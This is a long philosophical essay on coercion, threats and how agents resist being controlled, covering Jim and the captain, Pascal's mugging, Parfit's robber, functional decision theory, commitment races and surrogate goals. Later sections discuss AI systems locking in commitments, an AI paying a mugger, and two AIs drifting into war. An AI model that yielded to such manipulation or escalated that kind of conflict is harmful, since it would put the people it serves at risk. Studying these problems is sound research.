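Suppose the passer-by throws the bomb away from the children and kills the villain's enemy. Bazargan holds the villain more responsible for the death, because the villain could have chosen for nobody to be harmed and the passer-by could not. If the enemy could save her life by killing either of them, she should kill the villain. If the enemy dies, her family should seek compensation from the villain first.

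However, Bazargan denies that the coercion itself excuses the passer-by. He changes the case so that an old wartime bomb rolls off the roof by chance. The passer-by has the same options and does the same thing. It would be strange to hold him less responsible when a villain had thrown the bomb, especially if the passer-by couldn't tell the difference. Having so few options makes him less responsible, but equally so in both cases.

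Even if he was right to throw it, he wronged the woman he killed, because she had done nothing to lose her right to live. Bazargan concludes that she was permitted to defend herself against him if she could not stop the villain. On Bazargan's account, a person can be answerable for what he does even when someone else has settled what he will do, whereas Frankfurt holds that coercion excuses people by overwhelming them.

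The villain's intentions affect whether the agent should go along with her. The agent foresees the enemy's death but doesn't intend it, and many philosophers think it is worse to kill someone intentionally. Bazargan argues that the agent should still give the death the weight of an intentional killing, because the villain intends it and the agent would be carrying out her plan. Thomas Nagel and others would object that an intention counts only in the deliberations of the person who has it. Bazargan replies that we have some reason to prefer a world where nobody intentionally kills innocent people, whoever the killer would be. He also allows a person to give some extra weight to not being used, which can justify refusing when the two harms are nearly equal.

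Both considerations raise *c*, but only by a limited amount. A villain who fails with two hostages can go and find some more.

### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes a man called Jim who arrives in a small South American town on a botanical expedition. Soldiers have lined up twenty Indian villagers against a wall and are about to shoot them to deter others from protesting against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the others can go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers are begging Jim to accept.

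Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, think that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams agrees that Jim probably should, but doesn't think it is obvious. He objects to their idea that Jim is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill twenty people, but Jim won't have made him do it. The captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative.

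Nobody is trying to coerce Jim. The captain doesn't need his help and would hardly mind if he declined, so this isn't moral coercion as Bazargan defines it. But Williams notices that a utilitarian's decisions depend on what the people around him intend to do. Their projects, he writes, "determine his decision". If Pedro didn't intend to shoot anyone, Jim would have no reason to do so either.

In Williams's other example, George, a chemist with small children and no job, is opposed to chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a post developing them, and points out that otherwise it will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. The utilitarian advice is to take the job, so a rival whom George may never have met can get him to work on weapons he abhors by being keen on them. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong in this case. He says it is absurd to expect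 a man to drop a commitment he has built his life on because other people's projects have changed the utilitarian calculation.

A captain who did want to use Jim could do so easily if Jim's only goal was for as few people as possible to be killed. The captain could make him shoot a particular trade unionist by credibly threatening to shoot two other people. He could make Jim rob a bank by threatening to kill one hostage, and he could take another hostage whenever he wanted another bank robbed. Almost anyone could control Jim this way, because almost anyone is able to kill.

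### "I do not kill"

Jim might instead have a constraint, which is a value about his own conduct. If it is "I do not kill", he declines the captain's offer, and would still decline if two hundred people were against the wall, because the number of deaths is not part of what he is trying to control.

Kant describes a man with a constraint of this kind. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, a prince threatens to hang him at once unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. Kant leaves open whether the man will refuse, but claims he will admit that he could, however much he loves his life. If he refuses, he accepts the harm and the prince doesn't get his evidence.

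The harm from refusing falls on whoever is threatened. Kant's man would lose his own life, as Socrates did, but if Jim refused, people who are begging him to accept would die. Kant accepts that doing one's duty may harm others. In an essay on lying, printed in *Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*, he says that people owe each other the truth "however great the disadvantage that may arise from it to him or any other". Elsewhere he imagines an honest man whose family beg him to join in slandering an innocent woman, because his refusal will ruin them. Kant expects anyone who hears the story to admire the man for holding out, but the villagers' relatives might find it harder to admire Jim if he refused.

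They might call him squeamish and accuse him of putting his own feelings ahead of nineteen lives. Williams thinks this accusation can be unsettling but doesn't resolve the question. It treats Jim's horror at the killing as just an unpleasant experience, which would matter very little beside nineteen lives. But Jim may see his horror as a sign that the killing is wrong, and the accusation doesn't show that he is mistaken.

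The constraint protects Jim because he can always refuse to shoot, whatever the captain does. If a soldier forced Jim's finger onto the trigger, the soldier would be doing the killing. But other people can easily prevent Jim from achieving the goal that few people are killed.

This holds only if the constraint is about what he does now. Bazargan considers a villain who says, "Commit this harm now, or I will put you in a position where you are forced to commit ten like it later." Someone who wants to kill as little as possible over his whole life has a reason to obey, because he treats his own conduct as an outcome to improve, even though it is all he cares about. Bazargan also mentions a bomb-maker who has carelessly lost a bomb in a crowded area. A villain knows where it is and will tell her only if she kills his enemy first. If she does nothing, people will die because of what she has already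 done, so refusing would not keep her from causing deaths.

A constraint can also help a villain. Bazargan says that someone with an absolute constraint against doing harm would not comply in any of his three main cases, but this seems wrong about the case where the villain stands behind three children. She wants the bystander to hold his fire. If he would never kill innocent people, whatever the stakes, he will do as she wants, and she can murder her enemy in front of him. She needs his constraint to be strict, because a man who would shoot through the children if enough were at stake might still fire.

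A similar difficulty arises in Kant's essay, where a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Kant forbids the householder to lie to him, even if she cannot avoid answering. A murderer who knew that she never lied, and who could make her answer, could find out from her whether the victim was there.

People with constraints are predictable, and others can exploit that, but a villain who exploits a prohibition can only get its holder to obey it. The woman with the human shields stops the bystander from shooting, and could do so again tomorrow, but she can't use his refusal to kill innocent people to make him kill one.

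### A hundred lives, or a thousand

Few people would keep such a constraint whatever happened. Williams points out that one can reject utilitarianism without believing that some kinds of act are always wrong. He finds it hard to see how anyone could trust a list of such acts without supposing that it had supernatural authority. He suggests that, for any act a person would normally refuse to do, one can perhaps always imagine consequences of refusing so awful that doing it would be right.

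Suppose Jim will not kill one innocent person to save fifty, but will do it to save a hundred or more. A villain can't make him kill someone by threatening fifty people, but she can by threatening a thousand, if he believes her. His constraint only increases the size of the threat she needs to control him.

The villain may need more hostages if Jim doubts that she will kill them. Suppose he multiplies the number of hostages by the chance that she will kill them, and puts that chance at one in twenty. A thousand hostages then count as only fifty deaths, so she needs two thousand to reach a threshold of a hundred. Seizing two thousand people is difficult and likely to be noticed, so this threshold would protect Jim from most of the villains he is likely to meet, though not from a government with an army.

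Williams also describes a man for whom some acts are unthinkable. He won't treat killing one person as an option, even to save a hundred, so he never weighs one outcome against the other. Williams has some sympathy with him, observing that once people ask which extreme situations would justify a terrible act, they can easily start weighing consequences in less extreme situations too. A villain would also find this man hard to bargain with, since he won't discuss how many hostages would be enough to make him kill.

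### A mugger who has forgotten his gun

Claiming to have hostages is easier than taking them. The villain can also claim to have as many as they like, if the victim takes seriously even a very small chance that the claim is true.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduced the example that gave this problem its name. A stranger says that unless the victim gives him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our world to create and kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation, 3^^3 is already more than 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the victim multiplies any ordinary small probability by that number of deaths, the expected harm is far worse than losing five dollars.

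Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley and threatens to shoot him, but has forgotten his gun. So he makes offers instead. Pascal turns down several promises of money. Then the mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal any finite number of extra days of happy life.

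Pascal thinks the chance that the man can and will do this is 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he considers twice as many happy days twice as good, however many there are. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. On average, that offer is worth 100 happy days, which is more than the one his money is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

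Pascal could ignore this offer as safely as a travel agent's, but his own arithmetic tells him not to.

A mugger can use the same method with threats, by naming a bigger harm each time his victim refuses. Suppose the victim loses 1 unit by complying, and gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance (*p* = 10^-12) whatever its size. The right-hand column shows what happens if her concern has a limit, so that she counts no harm as more than 10^10 units.

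| Claimed harm | *p* × *h* with no limit | *p* × *h* with a limit of 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.001: refuses | 0.001: refuses |
| 10^12 | 1: indifferent | 0.01: refuses |
| 10^15 | 1,000: complies | 0.01: refuses |

Without the limit, the mugger gets what he wants as soon as he thinks of a large enough number. He has no weapon and no hostages. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson lists things that normally make a threat credible, including that the threatener seems able to carry it out, that the target can't easily avoid it, and that there is some reason to expect him to hold back if she complies. The mugger gives his victim almost no evidence for any of this, and he can't rely on what others like him have done, as a bluffer with a toy gun can. His power comes almost entirely from how his victim calculates what to do.

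### Limits and doubts

If the units are lives, a person whose concern stops at 10^10 would think it no worse for 20 billion people to die than for 10 billion. The limit protects her only against claims she finds sufficiently incredible. If the mugger were persuasive enough to raise *p* to one in a billion, the product would be 10^-9 × 10^10 = 10, and she would pay. If she lowered the limit, she would stop caring about differences between disasters that might really happen.

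She could also believe the mugger less as his claims grow. Bostrom's Pascal does this with money. He gives the man one chance in a thousand of bringing back ten times what is in the wallet, but a much lower chance of bringing back two thousand times as much. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) remarks that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. Pascal doesn't carry it through when the mugger starts offering days of life.

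How much this helps depends on how quickly her belief falls as the claimed harm grows. Suppose she begins with *p* × *h* at 0.001, for a claimed harm of 10^9. If *p* falls to a tenth every time the claim grows tenfold, the product stays at 0.001 and she never gives in, however large the claim. If *p* falls to a tenth only when the claim grows a hundredfold, the product reaches 1 at a claim of 10^15, and she gives in to anything larger.

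There are good reasons for the probability that the threat is real to fall quickly as the claimed number of hostages grows. A liar can easily exaggerate the number, and very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" along these lines, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead someone to dismiss such a claim even when the claim was probable enough to deserve attention.

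Yudkowsky imagined an artificial intelligence that assigned lower probability to hypotheses that took longer computer programs to describe. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the size of the claim would lower its probability far too little to offset the stakes. He thought that a person would laugh and keep the five dollars, but that a machine built to follow the calculation would hand over the money.

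Some of his readers replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill everyone after taking the money. In that case, as with Alice's button, the victim would have no reason to pay. But people do what they say slightly more often than chance, and if the stranger threatens enough people, even a minute difference in the odds of their being killed gives the victim a reason to pay.

Disbelief would be less useful against a mugger who said nothing strange. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a mugger wants a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about how long humanity's future could be, and to the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it. In another sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and they discuss how far that would help him with the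 next mugger.

### What the villain is using

The mugger needs a victim whose concern grows with the numbers, whose doubts don't keep up, and who will act on any calculation that favours paying. Valuing something isn't enough to make Pascal such a victim. Somebody could value happy days as much as he does, up to a few million of them, and keep his wallet. So could somebody who valued them without limit but whose belief in the mugger's promise fell fast enough as the number of days grew.

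The villain with fifty hostages needs much less. The passer-by can see that her hostages are real, so the number she claims gives him no reason to doubt her. Fifty deaths are also far below any limit on concern that a decent person would accept. If he refuses to kill for her, it will probably be because he has a constraint against killing, which would not rule out demands that don't involve killing.

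She could therefore ask for something it doesn't forbid. Bazargan mentions a villain who will kill an innocent person unless somebody gives her a thousand dollars. Paying her would not require anyone to kill, lie or break a promise. A man who would never shoot one person to save twenty could pay with a clear conscience. If he has the money and cares whether the hostage lives, he probably will, unless he has decided beforehand never to pay people who make such threats.

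## A robber, a safe and a victim who refuses

Resolving never to pay people who make threats is much easier than keeping the resolution when one of them is pointing a gun at your children. Derek Parfit describes a father in this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into the father's house and hears him calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders him to open the safe where he hoards his gold, and threatens to start shooting the children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

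The father thinks it would be foolish to obey. He or the children could tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so the robber may well kill them all once he has the gold. But it would also be foolish to ignore the threat, because the robber might shoot one child to show that he means it. The father has a drug within reach that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, and within seconds he is reeling about the room and saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." The robber tries torture. The father cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on.

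Parfit concludes that the robber is now powerless to get the safe opened and can only run before the police come. He also has less reason to kill anyone, because the father is unlikely in this state to note down the number of the robber's car. The father may hurt himself or the children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and Parfit thinks this risk is much smaller than the one the father has escaped.

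### Giving up the power to obey

Parfit calls the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of his options, which is called *commitment*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, and if the other driver sees him do it, she will swerve. A shopkeeper does something similar when he fits a time lock to his safe and posts a notice that the staff can't open it.

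Unlike a time lock, the drug leaves the father able to open the safe, and he still knows how. But it stops him from acting on what he cares about. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and he plainly feels the pain. A Stoic would have stopped minding the harm, and Jim's constraint would have made compliance worse than it was. The father's losses are the same as before he drank, so he can still use the compliance condition to tell which is bigger, but he doesn't act on the answer.

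The father had values when he drank the drug, because he did it to save his children. The drug has made him something like the practical tortoise, and one could say that he too has no values until it wears off. If it never wore off, he would be safe from robbers but no use to his children.

The drug works only if the robber notices the change in the father. If the father had still looked calm and sensible, the robber might have kept shooting children to persuade him, even though threats no longer had any effect. The change also has to last long enough. Here the police are coming, but a robber with more time could wait for the father to recover. Finally, the father needs a chance to take the drug. If the robber had said at the start that he would shoot everyone the moment the father touched a bottle, owning the drug would not have helped the father.

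### A known refusal

Few people have such a drug at hand. The father might do just as well if he decided in advance never to open the safe under threat, provided that robbers knew about this policy and he would really keep to it. Some made-up numbers illustrate when the policy would leave him better off.

| What happens | Father | Robber |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the father opens the safe | −10 | +10 |
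| Threat, the father refuses, and the robber shoots | −100 | −5 |

Shooting leaves the robber worse off because the police look much harder for a murderer than for a thief. Suppose he can tell beforehand whether the father yields to threats. If the father yields, the robber threatens him and gets the gold. If the father refuses, a threat will bring in no gold and carrying it out will leave the robber worse off by 5, so he stays at home. The father who yields loses 10 and the father who refuses loses nothing, although he loves his children just as much and is no better at defending them.

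The robber can be deterred without being certain that the father will refuse. Suppose he always carries out a threat that fails, since otherwise people would soon stop believing him. If he thinks there is a chance *s* that the father will give in, he expects to gain 10*s* − 5(1 − *s*), which is more than zero only if *s* is above one third. So he will leave the father alone if he thinks the father is more than two-thirds likely to refuse.

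A secret refuser gets none of this benefit. Robbers who take him for an ordinary father will threaten him as often as they threaten anyone else, and he will lose 100 each time instead of 10. He would do better to only seem like a refuser, because a perfect bluffer could scare off every robber who considers how his victim will respond, and open the safe for the rest. Parfit sets bluffing aside by imagining that people are *transparent*, meaning that they can't deceive one another about what they are disposed to do. Real people are only partly transparent, and a father who privately plans to give in may well show it.

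Some robbers may threaten everybody, whatever they know about the victim, and shoot anyone who refuses. Let *q* be the share of robbers who do this. A known yielder loses 10 to any robber who considers his house. A known refuser loses 100 to a robber of this kind and nothing to an ordinary one, so he loses 100*q* on average. Refusing is the better policy only if 100*q* is less than 10, so *q* must be below 0.1. If five robbers in a hundred are of this kind, the refuser loses 5 on average and the yielder loses 10. If twenty are, the refuser loses 20 on average, and yielding is better.

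One in ten is also Ellsberg's critical risk for these numbers, but the *p* in the compliance condition is the chance that the robber now in the room will shoot, while *q* is a share of all the robbers who might have come. For a known refuser the two can be very different, because ordinary robbers avoid his house and a robber who does turn up will almost certainly shoot. With *q* at 0.05, refusing is a good policy. But on the five occasions in a hundred when somebody threatens him, *p* is close to 1, and he loses 100 when he could have lost 10.

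### A robber who likes shooting

When someone says he will do something unless another person obeys him, Parfit calls it a *threat* if doing it would be worse for both of them, and a *warning* if it would be worse only for the other person. The ordinary robber makes a threat, because he loses 5 by shooting. A robber who enjoys shooting people, and gains 5 by it, gives only a warning. Even if he knows that the father has a policy of refusing, he has no reason to stay away, so the father is as exposed to the loss of 100 as he was before he had the policy.

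The robber still doesn't get the gold. If he means to shoot the children whatever happens, he hasn't given their father a reason to open the safe. But he may prefer the gold to shooting them and be willing to leave once he has it. In that case the father loses 90 more by refusing than by giving in, and his policy of refusing has gained him nothing, because this robber would have come anyway.

The father could make an exception and open the safe only for robbers who would truly enjoy shooting. This would make sense if he could recognize them and their number were fixed. But once robbers heard about the exception, every ordinary robber would have a reason to pretend to enjoy shooting, or to learn to enjoy it, and a convincing pretense would be worth 10 to him. So *q* depends partly on how victims respond. A father who makes no exceptions gives robbers no such reason, but he suffers the full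 loss when he meets one who isn't pretending.

Parfit imagines people who change themselves on purpose in this way. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, even when he knows it will be worse for him. If he is also transparent, everyone believes him, and he could make other people his slaves by threatening to destroy them along with himself. Parfit's answer is to become a transparent *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats even when he knows it will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who cared about his own interests would never threaten such a person, because he would carry out the threat and gain nothing.

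### Refusing without a drug

In Parfit's story the father has to make himself irrational before he can refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a rational agent could refuse without first changing itself. They compare three imaginary agents. Carl follows causal decision theory and chooses the act that will have the best effects. Eve follows evidential decision theory and chooses the act that would be the best news about the world she is in. Fiona follows their theory, *functional decision theory*. She considers what would happen if her way of deciding produced each possible answer, including what would happen in the mind of anyone who had predicted that answer.

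They test the three agents on a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people extremely well, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter to let him know.

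Carl and Eve both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they reason this way, so she can safely blackmail them. Beforehand, either of them would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse, such as Parfit's drug.

Fiona refuses even with the letter in her hand. She reasons that if her way of deciding leads to paying, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and started the program, and she will lose $1,000. If it leads to refusing, the blackmailer will have foreseen that too and almost certainly left her alone. So she refuses, and the blackmailer, who can follow this reasoning, doesn't write to her.

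Fiona doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her with a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048. It would be odd to imagine the calculator showing 3159 while the sum was still 7336. They think it is just as odd to imagine Fiona giving a different answer while an accurate prediction of her answer stays the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts 0.09 per cent of the time that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs Fiona 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while being someone who pays costs her $1,000, so she still refuses. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and above that she pays. (They give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay, presumably a misprint for 0.11.) In the father's case the corresponding rate is one in ten, because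 his gold is worth a tenth of what he would lose in a shooting. So Fiona is not a threat-ignorer. If she had the father's safe, and one robber in five would shoot her children whatever she was known to do, she would open it.

*Functional Decision Theory* also describes a case in which someone with no power to harm Eve can still control her. Eve has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest stranger, who predicts people perfectly, finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. When the letter arrives, Eve works out that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she doesn't, she has them. Paying would be much better news, so she pays.

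The stranger hasn't touched her house and couldn't have put termites in it. Her payment makes no difference to whether they are there. She is open to this kind of control because she treats good news as a reason to act. Carl and Fiona care just as much about their houses, but both keep their money.

### The robber is already here

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a man whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public. The man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. According to functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since this man is already being blackmailed.

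He rules out two easy answers. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not perfect, so a refuser can end up in this situation. The man is also certain that nothing like it will happen to him again, so he can't refuse in order to deter future blackmailers.

The objection is more disturbing in the father's case. He may have had excellent reasons for his policy, and it may have kept dozens of robbers away. But this robber has come, and he is going to shoot. If the father keeps the safe shut, he lets his children die for a policy whose benefit was deterring other robbers.

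Parfit took Schwarz's side many years earlier. He imagines sharing a desert island with a threat-fulfiller, who has a bomb and has used it to make Parfit his slave. Parfit turns himself into a transparent threat-ignorer, partly by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and this ends his slavery. One day the other man forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to ignore this threat, because he knew that ignoring it would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

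David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that was best for the agent to have. Schwarz thinks that functional decision theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. Parfit (2001) rejects an account of this kind. He also answers the further defence that people do better if they believe it, on the grounds that a useful belief can still be false.

In the comments under Schwarz's post, a reader quotes a reply to him by a writer who signs as dxu. dxu argues that to predict what someone will do, a blackmailer may have to imagine that person receiving the threat. The imagined person reasons just as the real one would, so someone who finds himself being blackmailed can't assume that he is the real one. His refusal may only determine what the blackmailer predicts, in which case the blackmailer will never send the threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real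 and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

The reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a complete copy of her victim's mind, since the copy would presumably feel just as sure. It has very little force against an ordinary burglar, who guesses from the look of the house and what he has heard in the pub, because his guess doesn't contain anyone who could wonder whether he exists.

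Another commenter, artifax, argues that if blackmailers never made mistakes, no refuser would ever receive a letter, so the situation in which he does worse than a yielder could not arise. If they do make mistakes, it can arise, but less often than the situations in which he does better. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average than those who follow causal decision theory. But he thinks the right test is how well people choose in each situation, however they got into it, and the yielder usually does better on that test. He admits that he can't prove it is the better test, and says that neither side can prove its judgement about the blackmailed man from neutral premises.

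For the question of control, it matters less which of them is right about the word "rational". Parfit on his island and Fiona with her letter both have values, and neither does what a threatener demands. But if Schwarz is right, a more limited version of the argument for necessity survives. An agent with ordinary values that has not bound itself beforehand and chooses rationally each time will give in to any credible threat that is worse to defy than to obey. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even this agent could sometimes refuse.

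It is also unclear how anyone would follow functional decision theory exactly. Fiona has to work out what the world would be like if a mathematical function gave an answer that it doesn't give. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to do this, and they acknowledge that this is the main open problem. The father can adopt a policy without any mathematics, but he has to keep to it when he hears his children crying. If robbers expect most fathers to give in at that point, his announcement won't keep them out.

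Schwarz would rather protect people by changing what they care about. If a blackmailed man is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit to her, refusing is rational even by causal decision theory, and she has no reason to try. In the compliance condition, his pride adds to *c*, the loss from complying. Someone who could avoid losing $1,000,000 by paying $1,000 would have to mind submitting more than he would mind losing another $999,000. The father would have to mind it by more than 90, the difference in value between his children and his gold, and pride that strong would frighten other people as well as robbers.

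Pride can also let other people control a man. If he can't bear to do as he is told, a neighbour may get him to sell his field by forbidding him to sell it. A policy of refusing threats doesn't have this weakness if it means doing whatever one would have done without the threat.

### Racing to commit

The robber can use Schelling's idea too. Suppose he takes a drug of his own before he leaves home, which ensures that he will shoot if the safe stays shut, whatever he learns on the way. If the father hears about this before he has settled on a policy, he has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100, and he opens the safe. If the father commits first and the robber hears about it in time, the robber stays at home. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the father refuses and the robber shoots. The father then loses 100 and the robber loses 5, and both would have preferred either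 of the other outcomes.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents can get caught in a race of this kind if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. Since whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, each wants to commit as soon as possible. They would all do better if they learned more about the world and one another before committing, but another agent may commit first while they are learning.

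Kokotajlo adds that the one who moves "first" is the one the other adjusts to, even if he decides later. The father could decide to refuse even robbers who took their drug before he had thought about the matter. Robbers who foresaw this would gain nothing by taking it early. But a robber could likewise decide to shoot fathers who refuse, however long ago they adopted that policy. Each hopes the other will adjust, and reasoning alone doesn't settle which of them will.

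Kokotajlo's main example suggests that people who only refused threats, and never made any, could still get into such a fight. Two artificial intelligences each commit themselves to resisting bullies and punishing them heavily. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

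The robber at the safe might likewise believe that the gold belonged to his grandmother until the father's family stole it. He would then think he was collecting a debt from a man who was keeping stolen goods by force. Suppose both he and the father have sworn never to give in to thieves. They would have to agree about who owns the gold to decide which of them is threatening the other, just as Nozick needed a baseline to tell threats from offers.

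Kokotajlo grants that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He worries mainly about artificial intelligence, because a program could bind itself by rewriting its own code, and others might be able to check that it had. People mostly can't do this, which he thinks is sometimes lucky. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked.

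The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, described a more recent version of the worry in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something they both want. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover that together they have claimed 120 per cent.

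### A sphere of platinum

If some commitments will collide anyway, it would help if less were at stake. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposes that an agent should start to care about something that doesn't matter, so that others will threaten that instead. (This is not the Baumann who replied to Bostrom.) In his example, the agent comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across should exist.

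Suppose the father could do this. He would now be at least as horrified by the sphere as by the death of his children, and the robber would know it. The robber would say, "Open the safe, or I will make the sphere." The father would still open it in most cases. Baumann wants him to respond just as he would have responded to the original threat. But if something goes wrong and the robber carries out his threat, he only makes a useless ball of metal, and the children are unharmed.

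Suppose that out of every ten robbers the father gives in to nine and refuses one, who does what he threatened. Without the sphere, the father loses 9 × 10 + 100 = 190. With it, he loses only the 90 in gold, measured by what he originally cared about. If a robber loses 5 by making the sphere, the same as by shooting, the ten robbers together still gain 90 − 5 = 85. So the father is better off, while the robbers are no worse off and rob him as often as before.

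Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version. They ask how people who send representatives to bargain for them can instruct those representatives so that everyone does better. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe*, roughly, if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used, so nobody has to predict who would have given in. The usual method is to make conflict less harmful but have the representatives bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

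It is hard to choose a good surrogate. The sphere should be rare, so that the father doesn't spend his days looking for one. It should have nothing to do with his children, or a robber could threaten both at once. It should also be about as easy to threaten as they are, and Baumann's example fails this test for a burglar. A solid platinum sphere of that size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so a burglar who already has a gun would find it much easier to threaten the children.

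The robber also has to believe that the father has changed. If he suspects a trick, he will go back to threatening the children. Once the father dreads the sphere, he has good reason to keep quiet about it, so Baumann suggests that he announce the change before he makes it.

Yudkowsky, who independently thought of something similar, objected that such an agent would change again. The father now minds the sphere as much as he used to mind the shooting, so by his new values he has gained nothing. He therefore has the same reason as before to find a surrogate, this time for the sphere, or to stop dreading it altogether. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, for instance by caring about keeping its new values. He also thinks that an agent who chooses policies, as Fiona does, might not need to change its values at all. If the best policy is to treat the sphere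 as a disaster whenever someone threatens to make it, the agent could just follow that policy.

Baumann doubts that people could deliberately change what they care about in this way. He mentions flags and holy books as possible exceptions, since people may react to the burning of a flag almost as if someone had attacked their country, but he calls the comparison debatable. He thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems, whose designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start. CLR has taken up this possibility. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February 2026 workshop on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan for testing whether AI models behave or reason in ways that would hinder such improvements. Neither surrogate goals nor this work on safe Pareto improvements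 is meant to stop threats from working.

Baumann says that an agent can combine a surrogate goal with other defences, including a commitment never to give in. He suggests adopting the surrogate first. Threateners lose by such a commitment and might punish people for making it, so the surrogate should already be in place so that the punishment also falls on something that doesn't matter. A father who refused every robber and had a believable surrogate would keep his gold, and his children would be safe even from robbers who carry out their threats after he refuses. They would not be safe from the robber who enjoys shooting people, because he would get no pleasure from making a sphere.

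## A citizen protected by law

In Parfit's story the police need at least fifteen minutes to reach the father's house. If they had been nearby, the robber would probably not have come, and the father wouldn't have needed a drug, a policy of refusing or a dread of platinum spheres. Those remedies all change the victim, but people more often try to limit what others can do to them, with locks, neighbours and above all the law. If these protections worked well enough, a woman could care about her shop and her son as much as she liked, and nobody could use them to control her.

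### Police and insurance

Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper to pay $1,000 or it will burn down her shop, which is worth $50,000. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the gang will do it if she refuses. Refusing would cost her $5,000 on average, so she pays.

Better policing might bring the chance down to 4 per cent, but refusing would still cost her $2,000 on average, so she would pay. She would also pay if she had insurance for three quarters of her loss but no better policing, because refusing would cost her $1,250 on average. With both, refusing would cost her $500 on average, so she would refuse. Better policing lowers *p* in the compliance condition and insurance lowers *h*, but she still cares about the shop as much as before.

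The gang could threaten her son instead, and no insurer can replace him. For such harms, the law has to work mainly on *p*, by making the gang afraid of prison.

Threats at work have a similar structure. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe an employer who will fire a woman unless she dresses as he wants. If she could find an equally good job the next day, she would leave. Few people can, so Ingham and Lovett suggest public provision for basic needs, which makes losing a job less bad, and stronger collective bargaining rights, which let workers respond by striking.

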